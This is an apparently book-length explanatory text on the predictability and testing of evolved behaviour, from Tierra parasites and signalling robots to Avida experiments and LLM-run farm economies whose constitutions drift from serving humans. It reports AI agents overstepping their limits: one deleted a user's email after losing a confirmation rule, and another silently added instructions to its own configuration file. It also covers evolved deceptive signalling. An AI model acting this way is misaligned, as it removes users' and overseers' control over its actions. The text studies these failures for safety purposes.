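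With mutation on, each successful strategy created an opening for another:

| Creature | Length | How it fares |
|---|---|---|
| Ancestor | 80 | Copies itself with its own routine |
| Parasite | 45 | Uses a neighbour's copying routine |
| Resistant host | 79 | Copies itself, and the first parasite dies out beside it |
| Later parasite | 51 | Gets round the resistance and coexists with that host |
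| Hyper-parasite | 80 | Takes over the processors of parasites |
| Social hyper-parasite | 61 | Reproduces only next to similar creatures |
| Cheater | 27 | Lies between social creatures and captures control as it passes |

The hyper-parasite exploits the parasite's dependence on borrowed code. Normally the copying routine returns control to the parasite when it finishes. The hyper-parasite's routine keeps control and loads the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's location and length. From then on, that processor makes copies of the hyper-parasite.

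This drove the parasites to extinction and left a population of close relatives, in which cooperation evolved. To return to the start of its code, a social creature jumps to a pattern at the end of the creature before it, and control continues from there into its own beginning. This helps the creature manage with 61 instructions, but it fails without a similar neighbour. It also allowed the cheaters to intercept control as it passed from one creature to the next.

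Ray writes that the creatures "invent their own fitness functions", because what helps one of them reproduce depends on the others around it. He also quotes Peter Cariani, who studied emergence in robotics, warning that such devices would not be useful for people's purposes, since their criteria might diverge from ours. Someone who wanted short, fast copying programs would have got some from Tierra, including one of 22 instructions that, according to the University of Delaware's Messenger, reproduced almost six times faster than the ancestor. But anyone judging by length alone would also have preferred the 45-instruction parasite, which cannot copy itself.

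Conflict may help preserve variety. Ray put hosts of 20 different lengths together, without mutation, and after 30 million instructions only the eight shortest remained. When he repeated the experiment with one type of parasite added, 16 lengths, including the parasite's, remained after 35 million instructions. This was a single comparison, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

Ray studied these relationships in detail only in runs that favoured small creatures. In long runs that favoured no particular size, populations stayed at lengths of around 80 and then changed abruptly to about 400 to 800. Tierra's design may have made parasites almost inevitable. *Environmental bias forces parasitism in Tierra* (2015) identified four sources of bias in the system, but its simulations with three of them removed still produced the original innovations.

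### Robots that signal food

In Tierra, the cooperators appeared after the population had become uniform, but Ray did not vary relatedness to see whether it was the cause. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, ran that kind of experiment. They evolved colonies of ten simulated robots in an arena three metres square, with a food source and a poison source. Both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. A robot gained a point for each twentieth of a second at the food and lost one for each twentieth of a second at the poison. It could also switch on a blue light that the others could see. Using the light carried no direct penalty, but only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others could lose its place.

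The scoring and the arena were the same throughout. The team varied two other things:

- **Relatedness.** Each colony consisted either of ten identical robots or of ten unrelated ones.
- **Level of selection.** The parents of the next generation were either the best 20% of all robots, whatever their colony, or all the robots from the best 20% of colonies.

Each of the four combinations had 20 separate populations of 100 colonies, which evolved for 500 generations, starting from random neural networks. For comparison, the team evolved colonies whose blue lights did not work.

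| Colony members | Selection among | Signals that evolved | Scores compared with no lights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Colonies | Honest | Higher |
| Identical | Individuals | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Colonies | Honest | Higher |
| Unrelated | Individuals | Deceptive | Lower |

Honest signals took two forms. When selection acted on colonies of identical robots, 12 of the 20 populations evolved to light up near food and to approach blue light. In the other eight, robots lit up near poison, and in seven of those they also avoided blue light. Populations that signalled food scored higher, averaging about 260 compared with 197 for those that signalled poison, but no population switched systems in the last 200 generations. A robot that changed only its signal would have misled the rest of its colony, and one that changed only its response would have misinterpreted the colony's signals.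 So even without any conflict of interest, a population can get stuck with the worse of two signalling systems.

Unrelated robots under individual selection evolved to light up far from the food, yet in 17 of the 20 populations robots were still attracted to the light. Floreano and colleagues suggest that this attraction arose in early generations, when robots flashed at random. Because robots gathered at the food, there was more blue light there, and approaching it helped others find the food. In their account, once most robots approached blue light, a robot could keep a place at the food by flashing somewhere else. Although every robot came from parents selected for finding food, these colonies scored lower than colonies that could not signal.

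*The Evolution of Information Suppression in Communicating Robots with Conflicting Interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) describes a later experiment in which competing robots again flashed at random near food, giving away its position. They quickly evolved to conceal it, but never stopped signalling completely. As their light revealed less, other robots gained less by following it and a robot lost less by flashing. Selection against flashing therefore weakened until new mutations balanced it. After about 500 generations, according to Discover's *Robots evolve to deceive one another*, around 60% of the robots never lit up near food and about 10% did so most of the time. A third were strongly attracted to blue light and another third were repelled by it. An engineer who sampled only a few robots from such a population could easily misjudge the rest.

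### Relatives, groups and enforcement

The hawk-dove game shows why relatedness helps. Suppose that a player meets a copy of its own strategy with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Hawks then have to fight other hawks more often, and the proportion of hawks at equilibrium becomes

p = 1/2 − r/(1 − r).

With r = 0, half the population are hawks, as before, and the average payoff is 0.5. With r = 0.2, the share of hawks falls to a quarter and the average payoff rises to 0.8. Once r reaches one third, the formula gives no hawks.

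Experiments with robots fit this broad pattern. Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2010), in *Relatedness influences signal reliability in evolving robots*, found a strong positive correlation between how closely related robots were and how reliable their signals became. *Signalling and social learning in swarms of robots* states that the closer each robot's interest is to the welfare of the group, the better the swarm does on the objective its user has set.

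Relatedness has to be maintained, however. Floreano's team rebuilt every colony in each generation from ten copies of one genome, so no cheater could arise within a colony. Tierra's population had become uniform on its own, and nothing prevented mutation from producing the 27-instruction cheater.

Selecting whole groups can replace relatedness to some extent, since unrelated robots also evolved honest signals when selection acted on colonies. But when the lights were disabled, unrelated robots under colony selection had the lowest scores, below even unrelated robots under individual selection, probably because a poor robot in a good colony gets copied along with its better companions. Group selection serves the designer only if groups succeed by doing what the designer wants, which Floreano and colleagues ensured by scoring colonies on food.

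Enforcement, the third possibility, penalises departures from the shared purpose, but it may not bring perfect compliance. In the model in *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling*, agents can settle at a mixture of honesty and deception, depending on the level of punishment. Signals are honest often enough that listeners keep paying attention, so agents can still gain from an occasional lie.

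### Farms with constitutions

Sometimes the shared purpose benefits someone outside the population, and then neither relatedness nor the growth of successful groups will sustain it. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, examines this case with a simulated economy of 100 farms, half growing barley and half growing hops. A language model manages each farm according to a "constitution", a short list of principles in plain English. Each round has five steps:

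1. Every farm chooses a seed to plant.
2. Barley and hops farms meet in random pairs, read each other's constitutions and decide whether to trade. They can make beer only if both agree.
3. Each farm decides how much of its beer to send to humans and invests the rest in expansion.
4. Forty farms die. New ones replace them and inherit the constitutions of existing farms, with chances proportional to the beer each invested.
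5. Every farm revises its constitution in the light of its recent results. With a probability of 25%, it first has one principle rewritten from scratch.

Beer for humans does not help a farm grow, so selection works against generosity. Chassang contrasts this with human societies, where punishing selfish members can help the whole group prosper. A group of generous farms, however, grows more slowly than a group of selfish ones.

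Chassang started populations with four different constitutions and ran each ten times for 100 rounds. All four required farms to give at least half their beer to humans, with one exception in the fourth. Altruists had no rule about trade. Enforcers refused to trade with partners who did not promise humans at least 40%. Norm enforcers also refused partners who did not follow the same trading rules, including this one. Pragmatic norm enforcers relaxed their trading rules whenever the average share sent to humans had fallen below 40%, and lowered their own minimum share to 30% if the trading partner had made no commitment to share.

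| Starting constitution | Average share of beer sent to humans | Total beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 77% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. By rounds 80 to 100, the share had fallen to about 6% in the first three groups. The pragmatic group's share stayed above that of the other enforcers throughout but also kept falling. Norm enforcers refused so many trades that humans received hardly more beer from them than from ordinary enforcers, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

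A mathematical version of the game explains much of this. Where every farm shares and refuses selfish partners, a farm that drops the refusal rule loses nothing, because no other farm checks for it. Once enough farms have dropped it, selfish farms can find partners. Adding a rule against partners that lack the refusal rule doesn't solve the problem, because farms can drop the added rule in the same way. The norm enforcers' rule prevents this by requiring partners to follow that same rule, so a farm that weakens it in any way loses its partners.

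That protection works only while norm enforcers are common. If u is the proportion of selfish farms and enforcers give humans a share s, a selfish farm can invest u on average, since only other selfish farms trade with it, and an enforcer can invest (1 − s)(1 − u). With s = 1/2, selfish farms grow faster once they exceed a third of the population. Unlike in the hawk-dove game, each strategy gains from being common, so selfish farms then take over, and enforcers can recover only if they exceed two thirds of the population.

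If mutations keep occurring, a small population crosses the lower threshold much more often. For N farms and very rare mutations, the long-run share of enforcers is

(1 − s)<sup>N−1</sup> / (1 + (1 − s)<sup>N−1</sup>).

With ten farms and s = 1/2, this is 1/513, or about 0.2%. Pragmatic enforcers do better because, in the mathematical model, they stop both sharing and refusing trade when they are in a minority, so they never grow more slowly than selfish farms. With suitable thresholds, their population spends at least half its time with all farms pragmatic and humans receiving their share.

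This calculation assumes that selfish farms become enforcers as often as enforcers become selfish. In the simulation, revision was probably far more one-sided, since there are more ways to weaken a principle than to restore it. Farms rarely became purely selfish in one step. Their commitments to humans became vaguer or conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth, because the constitution had only ten places.

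Chassang makes enforcement easier by assuming that farms can read each other's constitutions and that none can produce anything without a partner. If agents could hide their principles, or if a few of them controlled all production, refusing to trade would achieve little. Chassang also chose very high rates of death and revision to save computing costs, so the number of rounds before the decline does not indicate how long it would take elsewhere.

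### Competition in Core War

Conflict within a population may be hard to remove, so it would help to know where it tends to lead. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) looked for common outcomes in Core War, a programming game from 1984. Programs called warriors share one memory, and each tries to be the last one running by making the others crash. Unlike Tierra's creatures, warriors can overwrite one another.

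The team, from MIT and the company Sakana AI, used a language model to write and mutate warriors. When they evolved a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written opponents, the warriors together beat or tied with 96.3% of those opponents. A single warrior beat or tied with only 27.9% on average, because each had adapted to one opponent. The team then evolved warriors in successive rounds, requiring each new warrior to beat its predecessors. They repeated this from 96 starting warriors and tested the resulting warriors against 317 human-written programs.

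Over the rounds, warriors did better against opponents they had never met, and warriors from separate runs became more alike in which opponents they beat. The tendency was weak and did not appear in every run, and the team estimated that full convergence would take an exponential number of rounds. Training against up to ten predecessors instead of only the latest led to 77% fewer rock-paper-scissors cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

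A wide range of opponents therefore seems to favour general strategies over narrow ones. But the earlier warriors in this experiment could not adapt in return or become rarer as they lost. The experiment lacked the feedback that keeps both hawks and doves in a population, so a population like Tierra's might well not converge in the same way.

The warriors' code remained about as varied across runs as at the start, much as Avida programs with the same behaviour can have entirely different instructions. Even so, a simple statistical model given only a warrior's source code could account for 46% of the variation in how many human-written opponents the warrior would beat or tie with.

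## How far evolved behaviour can be predicted

Running a Core War program against opponents is the surest way to find out how good it is, even when its source code is available. Predicting what evolution will produce is harder still, because there is no program to examine yet.

### Limits of principle

In 1997 Mark Bedau called a system's large-scale state "weakly emergent" if it can be derived from the rules for the parts, the starting state and any outside influences, but only by simulating what the parts do step by step. One well-known example is the R-pentomino in the Game of Life, a pattern of five live cells that keeps changing for 1,103 steps before it settles down. The game's rules fit into two sentences, but the way to find that number is to run the pattern and count the steps.

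Weakly emergent behaviour can still be predicted by anyone who can simulate it faster than the real system runs. Repeated simulations also reveal regularities that nobody has derived from the rules. Langton's ant, for example, has built its highway from every finite starting pattern that people have tried, so an observer can predict the highway with some confidence before the ant moves.

Henry Rice proved a different kind of limit in 1953. His theorem covers any property of what a program does, as opposed to what its code looks like, that some programs have and others lack. No single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a property. For example, no checker can tell for every program whether it will ever switch on a robot's left motor.

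1. Take any program P, and write a program Q that runs P with the motor disconnected, then switches on the motor if P finishes.
2. Q switches on the motor exactly when P finishes, so the checker's answer about Q would reveal whether P ever finishes.
3. Alan Turing had proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem concerns a single procedure for all programs, so it does not stop anyone from proving what a particular program will do, as an engineer can for the wall-following robot with its two routines. It also allows checkers that sometimes answer "don't know". The theorem depends on unlimited running time, and anyone can find out whether an Avida organism will perform a task within its first 1,500 instructions, on given inputs, by running those instructions. It has no bearing on frequencies either, so a researcher who cannot derive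 what the next population will evolve may still know, from hundreds of earlier ones, that about one in twelve evolves a certain skill.

### Certificates that expire

Forecasts from past runs assume that the future will resemble the past, and open-ended search is meant to prevent exactly that. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that such systems need their own safety research before anyone deploys them. They adopt a definition that Edward Hughes and colleagues proposed in 2024, which makes open-endedness relative to an observer. Let A<sub>t</sub> be the system's result at time t, M<sub>t</sub> the model that the observer has formed from all results up to t, and L(M, A) a measure of how badly model M predicts result A. E stands for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

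- **Novelty.** For every t and every later t′, there is a still later t* such that E[L(M<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t′</sub>)] < E[L(M<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t*</sub>)].
- **Learnability.** Whenever t < t′ < t*, E[L(M<sub>t</sub>, A<sub>t*</sub>)] > E[L(M<sub>t′</sub>, A<sub>t*</sub>)].

An observer who stops learning at time t will therefore always meet later results that are harder to predict, while one who keeps watching will get better at predicting later ones. Television noise does not qualify, because watching more of it does not make it easier to predict. A ticking clock does not qualify, because it never becomes harder to predict.

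Sheth and colleagues infer that nobody can verify the safety of such a system once and for all. They write h(A) for the harm that a result A does and define the risk the observer sees at time t as R<sub>t</sub>(A) = E[h(A) | M<sub>t</sub>]. A result is acceptable if this risk is no greater than a threshold ε. Certification fails if one result is acceptable and the risk of a later one exceeds ε.

However, the two conditions, novelty and learnability, concern how well an observer predicts, while h concerns harm, and nothing in the definition connects them. A program that composed ever more inventive melodies could satisfy both conditions forever with h at zero. Sheth and colleagues grant that some future results may be benign. They also state that a parallel formula for alignment with human values does not follow from novelty and learnability alone.

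Their formula also leaves out the case that should worry an inspector more, where a later result looks acceptable at time t but turns out not to be. It evaluates both results with the observer's model at time t, so it covers only later results that the observer can already see are too risky. In those cases, an inspector could know in advance when a certificate would stop being valid.

Passing an inspection is limited evidence that a system's later results will be safe. Suppose that each new result has one chance in 1,000 of being harmful. An inspector who examines 100 results will find nothing wrong about 90% of the time and may reasonably approve the system. Yet the chance that at least one of the next 1,000 results is harmful is 63%. This is true even if the system is not open-ended, because a small constant risk adds up over many results. In an open-ended system, the rate of harmful results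 may also change, and the 100 inspected results then provide little information about whether the new rate is higher or lower. An out-of-date approval is a reason to inspect the system again, but it does not show that the system has become dangerous.

Sheth and colleagues support their case with incidents involving OpenClaw, software that lets a language model act on a user's behalf. One agent began deleting a user's email after it condensed its working memory and lost an instruction to ask for confirmation first. Another reportedly scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed only two weeks later. Both incidents show that a check can lapse when a system's internal state changes. They are weaker evidence of novelty, since deleting email is hardly a new kind of behaviour.

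Sheth and colleagues think ordinary reinforcement learning is more predictable, because a fixed reward makes high-reward behaviour more likely than low-reward behaviour. This helps predict an agent's score, but not necessarily how the agent will achieve it. OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents also had a fixed reward, yet their designers did not foresee that seekers would surf on boxes.

### Replaying the tape

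Researchers test how predictable an evolved outcome is by restarting evolution and seeing how often the outcome recurs. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould made the idea famous in 1989 with a thought experiment about rewinding the tape of life and letting it run again. He expected the replay to produce a very different living world, and regretted that nobody could perform the experiment. Blount, Lenski and Losos, in *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, review the many small versions that biologists have since carried out. They note that Gould used "contingency" to mean both that an outcome can differ between runs that start from identical conditions and that it can depend on earlier events in a lineage's history.

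Michael Travisano and colleagues found a way to measure both in 1995, using the bacterium *Escherichia coli*. As Bundy, Ofria and Lenski (2021), in *How the footprint of history shapes the evolution of digital organisms*, describe it, 12 populations first lived on the sugar glucose for 2,000 generations. The team then took three clones from each and let these 36 new populations evolve for 1,000 generations on another sugar, maltose. They divided the outcome into three contributions:

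- **Adaptation** is the change in the overall average between the founders and their descendants.
- **Chance** is the variation among populations that descend from the same founder.
- **History** is the variation among groups of populations that descend from different founders.

Suppose three founders have trait values of 10, 12 and 14, and each starts two populations. If every pair ends at 29 and 31, adaptation has raised the average from 12 to 30. The two members of each pair differ by chance, and history has had no lasting effect, because all pairs have the same average. If the pairs instead end at 9 and 11, 11 and 13, and 13 and 15, adaptation has not changed the average and the founders' differences remain in full.

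The bacteria's fitness resembled the first case, because selection on maltose largely erased the differences that had built up on glucose. Cell size, which selection did not act on directly, still depended heavily on the founder. Someone who knew only the new environment could therefore have predicted fitness fairly well but cell size poorly.

### Many routes to one function

In Avida, researchers can also see how each population reached its result. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) examined how a complicated skill could arise from small random changes. The researchers rewarded nine logic functions. The hardest, EQU ("equals"), compares two strings of 32 binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they agree. Avida's only logical instruction is *nand*, and EQU requires at least five uses of it. The reward doubled with each additional *nand* a function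 required, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU.

The team started each of 50 populations from 3,600 copies of the same ancestor, which could reproduce but perform none of the functions. All 50 had the same rules and rewards, but EQU evolved in 23. Before the experiment, a forecast of whether a particular population would evolve EQU could therefore have been little better than a coin toss.

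The routes varied much more than the outcome. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough to produce EQU, but the actual lineages took between 51 and 721 steps. Lenski and colleagues counted a step whenever an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The parents of the first organisms with EQU could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions. No single simpler function was indispensable, because each was missing in at least one parent. Knockout tests, which disable one instruction at a time, showed that the minimum number of instructions the finished programs used for EQU ranged from 17 to 43.

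In one lineage, immediate progress would have been a misleading guide to what evolved next. At step 110, a mutation destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had this genotype, but the next mutation produced EQU. When the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the new organism, EQU disappeared, so the function depended on that mutation in that program. In two other populations, they also found that EQU depended on a harmful mutation that came just before it.

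Knowing whether the environment rewarded simpler functions would have helped far more in predicting whether EQU would evolve than studying the ancestor's code. Lenski and colleagues ran 360 more populations in 36 environments, each of which left one or two of the simpler functions unrewarded. EQU evolved in 124 of them, or 34%, compared with 46% when all functions were rewarded, and the difference could be due to chance. When they rewarded EQU alone, none of 50 populations evolved it, even though these populations tried more genotypes on average (21.5 million, compared with 12.2 million). None in 50 is still compatible with a true chance of up to about 6%.

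### Old habits in new environments

Engineers rarely evolve behaviour from scratch. A robot controller that has adapted to one building may have to adapt to another, and a forecast of its behaviour there has to account for its earlier adaptation. In *Influence of chance, history, and adaptation on digital evolution*, Wagenaar and Adami (2004) moved clones of adapted Avida populations to new environments. The clones adapted quickly, but their history still significantly affected their fitness. History mattered more when the old and new environments were similar, and adaptation was also slower in those cases. Populations soon lost the ability to perform computations that were no longer rewarded. Populations that had evolved few computations in the old environment could not acquire them in the new one.

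Unrewarded computations disappear quickly, so a designer should expect to lose an evolved behaviour they value if the new environment does not reward it.

Bundy and colleagues repeated the experiment on a larger scale and varied the length of the history. Ten populations evolved in an environment that rewarded 38 logic functions. The researchers copied the most common genotype from each population after 20,000, 100,000 and 500,000 updates, Avida's unit of time. Bundy (2021), in *Replaying Life's Virtual Tape*, puts the shortest history at around 3,000 generations and the longest at around 65,000. Each of the 30 genotypes then founded ten populations in each of two new environments, and all 600 populations evolved for 100,000 updates. The "overlapping" environment rewarded the original 38 functions and 38 others. The "orthogonal" environment rewarded only the 38 others.

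After a short history, adaptation had the largest effect on fitness in both environments. In the overlapping environment, it contributed several times as much as history. The longest history contributed as much to fitness as adaptation in the overlapping environment, or slightly more. In the orthogonal environment, adaptation overtook even the longest history within a few thousand updates and stayed ahead, although the populations had spent five times as long in the old environment as in the new one.

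Bundy and colleagues attribute the contrast to whether the new environment still rewarded the old skills. The overlapping environment did, so populations that arrived with better skills kept their lead. In the orthogonal environment, all populations had to acquire new skills. To check whether the contrast was due to chance, the team took the descendants of each original population and divided the fitness they gained after a short history by the fitness they gained after a long one, in each environment. This ratio was higher in the overlapping environment for all ten original populations. If the environments did not differ in this respect, all ten differences would go in the same direction by chance in only about 2 of every 1,000 experiments.

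Genome length followed the same pattern as cell size in the bacteria. Chance and history explained most of the variation in length in both environments, and adaptation explained hardly any, because selection on length was weak.

An evolved system reused in a slightly changed environment keeps most of its skills, but how well it does there depends more on its particular past than it would in a very different environment. Tests on one lineage are therefore a poor guide to another. In a very different environment, lineages with different pasts become easier to predict as a group, but only after they have lost the advantages that might have made them worth reusing.

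### When learning becomes likely

EQU evolved in nearly half the populations. Rarer skills are harder to forecast, and the best evidence about them concerns learning. *Potentiating Mutations Facilitate the Evolution of Associative Learning in Digital Organisms* (Ferguson and Ofria, 2023) used a simpler version of the trail built by Pontes and colleagues. As before, the numbers marking left and right turns differed for every organism, so each had to learn at least one of them during its life. A wrong move put the organism in an error state, from which it had to step back. Every correct move raised fitness by 25%, up to a maximum score of 300. A left turn always came before the first right turn, so the best strategy was to remember the first turn number as "left" and treat any other as "right".

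Ferguson and Ofria evolved 200 populations from an ancestor that could only reproduce. They then tested the most common final genotype from each population in 100 trials:

| Behaviour | Populations |
|---|---|
| Learning | 16 |
| Learning in some trials, too little progress in others | 15 |
| Error correction | 140 |
| Error correction in some trials, too little progress in others | 2 |
| A mixture of learning and error correction | 3 |
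| Too little progress to classify | 24 |

Error correction is the turn-and-step-back reflex that Pontes and colleagues had also found. Predicting it for every population would have been right 70% of the time, but wrong for every population that evolved to learn.

To find out when learning had become likely, the researchers measured *potentiation*, the probability that a given trait evolves from a given starting genotype. They took an ancestor from a lineage that had eventually evolved learning, used it to start about 50 new populations, and counted how many evolved learning. Each new population ran only for the time that had remained in the original experiment. They did this for every 50th step of four lineages, and then for every step in the stretch where potentiation had risen most.

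In lineage A, potentiation (the chance that learning would evolve) fluctuated around 8% for a long time. It was 20% at step 400, 44% at step 450 and 84% at step 500. Fifty replays give only a rough estimate, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 33% at step 400 and from 71% to 92% at step 500. Even so, potentiation had clearly gone from low to high within 100 steps. Learning did not appear until step 537.

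The step-by-step replays showed that potentiation rose unevenly. A mutation at step 432 took it above 50% by adding a comparison that the program did not yet use for anything important. Potentiation then fell back to 20% by step 480, as further mutations broke up code that stored the number for a left turn. That code served no purpose at the time but would have been useful for learning. At step 484, another mutation raised potentiation to 92% by making an instruction in the program's main loop redundant, without affecting fitness. A mutation at step 516 could therefore replace that instruction with a right turn without doing any damage, which moved the lineage towards learning.

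All four lineages contained a single step with a large jump, of between 36 and 64 percentage points:

| Lineage | Step with the largest jump | Effect on fitness at the time | Step at which learning appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 484 | None | 537 |
| B | 104 | Beneficial | 195 |
| C | 279 | Harmful | 305 |
| D | 548 | None | 556 |

The largest jump came from the harmful mutation in lineage C. Before it, the organisms could learn only when the number for left was smaller than the number for right. The mutation replaced this "less than" comparison with a test for equality, which at first destroyed their ability to learn. Six steps later, a second mutation combined with it and greatly increased fitness.

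Ferguson and Ofria looked for a feature that these mutations shared. In lineage D, the jump meant that one more mutation could produce learning. In lineage A, it multiplied the fitness that nearby learning programs would have. In lineage B, there was no learning program within two mutations before or after the jump, so even a complete search of close variants would have found none. The researchers could explain these mutations afterwards, at least partly, but found no sign that could have identified them when they arose.

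They also point out that four lineages are too few to support strong claims. All four came from populations that had succeeded, and three of them were the shortest of the 16.

### Fifty more lineages

*An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution* (Ferguson, 2024) therefore repeated the study with 50 lineages. This time the turns came in random order, which made learning harder, and learning evolved in only 50 of 4,000 populations (1.25%). The learners had higher fitness than organisms with any other strategy, so learning was rare because evolution seldom found a route to it. A forecaster who knew only each strategy's fitness would have badly overestimated how often learning would evolve.

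Ferguson replayed all 50 lineages and found in each a single step with a statistically significant jump in potentiation. The jumps ranged from 20 to 88 percentage points, with a median of 38. Most steps did not change potentiation, and the median change over all the steps that Ferguson replayed individually was zero.

The smallest jumps deserve some caution. If the true chance of learning stayed at 50% for 50 steps, each estimate from 50 replays would typically be off by about 7 percentage points. The difference between two neighbouring estimates would be off by about 10, and the largest apparent rise would often exceed 20 through luck alone. The significance tests compare each lineage's largest jump with the step just before it, but they don't account for that jump having been chosen as the largest of many. Nine of the 50 jumps passed only the weakest test and may well be noise, but the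 32 that passed the strictest test are very unlikely to be due to chance.

With 50 cases, Ferguson could search for warning signs more thoroughly. An early guess had been that mutations that open new paths tend to be harmful at first, since selection would already have found the beneficial ones. The evidence contradicted it:

- 28 of the 50 steps had no significant effect on fitness, and in 15 of these the organism behaved exactly as its parent had.
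- 21 raised fitness, many of them only slightly.
- One lowered fitness, by less than 1%.

The organism's general strategy stayed the same in 43 of the 50, so someone monitoring both fitness and behaviour would have seen little or nothing unusual when learning became likely. A rise in potentiation also does not guarantee that learning will evolve. Ferguson replayed ten populations that never evolved learning, and one of them had at some point reached a 46% chance of doing so.

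Studies of bacteria give mixed support. In *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, either of two single mutations raised the chance of evolving resistance to a high dose of the antibiotic colistin from below 5% to above 70%. The best-known case looks more gradual. In an experiment that has run for more than 65,000 generations, one of 12 *E. coli* populations evolved the ability to live on citrate in the presence of oxygen. The trait evolved again in none of 30 replays from generation 31,500 and in four of 30 from generation 32,000. Ferguson suggests several reasons for the difference from Avida. An Avida organism with 100 instructions has about 9,000 possible single mutations, while *E. coli* has more than 13 million possible substitutions, so any particular one is much less likely to occur. Ferguson also counted organisms as learners only once they learned well, whereas biologists recorded citrate use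 while it was still weak and easy to lose.

### What the replays measure

A potentiation of 84% is more conditional than a forecast made at the time would have been, because Ferguson and Ofria started each replay from a single genotype on the line that eventually won. In the original population, a new mutation began in one organism among as many as 3,600 and could easily have died out.

*Summarizing Populations*, by Escondo and Ferguson, measured how the choice of starting organisms affects replay estimates. They evolved populations of 1,000 organisms, each a string of 20 binary digits, and estimated each population's potentiation, the chance that it would reach the best possible string. They compared replays from exact copies of the whole population with replays from one selected genotype. Genotypes from the winning line consistently gave overestimates. The most common genotype of the moment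 gave underestimates, because it leaves out rare organisms that may matter later. Random samples of 10% of the population came fairly close on average, but individual samples could be far off. Escondo and Ferguson conclude that the 2023 study probably overestimated potentiation on average and detected rises too early. The citrate replays, which started from single clones, probably err in the other direction.

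Predicting how a population will evolve can require knowing where its organisms are as well as which genotypes are present. In another experiment in the thesis, 512 organisms lived in a single line and needed six mutations to gain a large advantage. Each of the first five lowered fitness by about 12%. When a fitter type was already spreading along the line, organisms at its leading edge could carry some of these harmful mutations and still outcompete the older type in front of them, so the population became much more likely to complete all six. When Ferguson shuffled the organisms' positions without changing the organisms themselves, the population became less likely to do so.

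### What a forecast can cover

Across these experiments, performance under strong selection is the easiest to predict. Blount and colleagues found the same pattern in their review, which mostly covers work on microbes. Replicate populations often reach similar overall fitness, but differ more in the traits that produce it and still more in their genes. Related populations tend to evolve the same solutions, but less so as their histories diverge.

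However, Blount and colleagues report that replicates with similar fitness in the environment where they evolved commonly differ more in other environments. An engineer who evolves ten controllers that score equally well has good reason to expect a similar score from an eleventh. The scores are much weaker evidence that all eleven will behave alike in a new building, because the controllers may work in different ways.

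Evolution may be steadier when individuals can adjust their behaviour. In work included in Ferguson's thesis, Alexander Lalejini and colleagues evolved Avida populations in an environment that switched between two states. Populations whose members could adjust their behaviour to the current state changed less over time, kept more of their newly evolved useful traits and accumulated fewer harmful ones than populations whose members could not. The switching was regular and the organisms could sense it, so the result may not extend to changes that come without warning.

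Traits under weak selection, such as genome length, are hard to predict from the environment, though knowing a lineage's history helps somewhat. The mechanism behind a skill is harder to predict. For example, populations evolved the ability to perform the logic function EQU by different routes.

A rare skill can be unlikely to evolve in any single run but likely to evolve at least once over many runs. A skill that evolves in 1.25% of populations will almost certainly not appear in the next one, but the chance that it appears at least once across 100 populations is about 72%. A researcher who runs a search many times should therefore plan for outcomes that would be surprising in a single run, including exploits.

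Replays can give such odds only for a behaviour that someone has already described. Ferguson and Ofria could count learners because they had defined learning and written a test for it. Before Krcah saw his jumping creatures fall on their heads, nobody would have thought to measure how often that behaviour evolves.

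## Testing evolved behaviour before it is used

Engineers can test an evolved behaviour before anyone depends on it, even when nobody can predict what evolution will produce. Ronald and Sipper think that emergent technology needs more testing than conventional technology does. Engineers know the range of conditions in which the theory behind a conventional design holds, so they can say in advance under what conditions a beam will bear its load. No theory gives such a range for an evolved controller. Ronald and Sipper therefore propose that companies apply their emergence test when they review a product's risks before launch. A classically engineered product would need only minimal testing. If the product contained any emergent technology, the company would have to examine its testing process strictly before it signed off the design.

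Their proposal leaves open how much testing is enough. Part of the answer is arithmetic.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a controller fails in 1% of trials and the trials are independent. The chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is 0.99<sup>n</sup>. This is still 37% after 100 trials, so 100 clean trials are only weak evidence that a controller's failure rate is below 1%. After 299 trials the chance drops just below 5%. An engineer who has seen 299 clean trials can therefore rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence, meaning that if the rate were that high, 299 clean trials in a row would occur less than 5% of the time. If one of the trials fails, the engineer needs 473 in total to support the same claim.

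The number of clean trials needed to rule out a given failure rate is roughly three divided by that rate. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials, and 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956. The 299 trials that rule out a rate of 1 in 100 may be plenty for a robot that drops litter, but they are far too few for a brake, which could still fail almost 1% of the time.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble use. The face scanner at city hall could have passed many tests under laboratory lighting. Trials can also be less independent than they seem. If an engineer runs 300 trials of a cleaning robot, 100 in each of three buildings, the trials sample only three buildings. Suppose that one building in five has glass doors that confuse the robot. The chance that none of the three has such doors is 0.8<sup>3</sup>, or 51%, and more trials in the same buildings would not reduce it. The engineer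 would need 14 buildings for a 95% chance of including at least one with such doors.

Evolution complicates testing because it produces many candidates. If 100 controllers all fail 1% of the time and each faces 299 trials, about five will pass every trial by luck. An engineer who picks one of those five learns almost nothing about it from its clean record. Testing the chosen controller on a new set of trials solves this problem.

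### An antenna for three satellites

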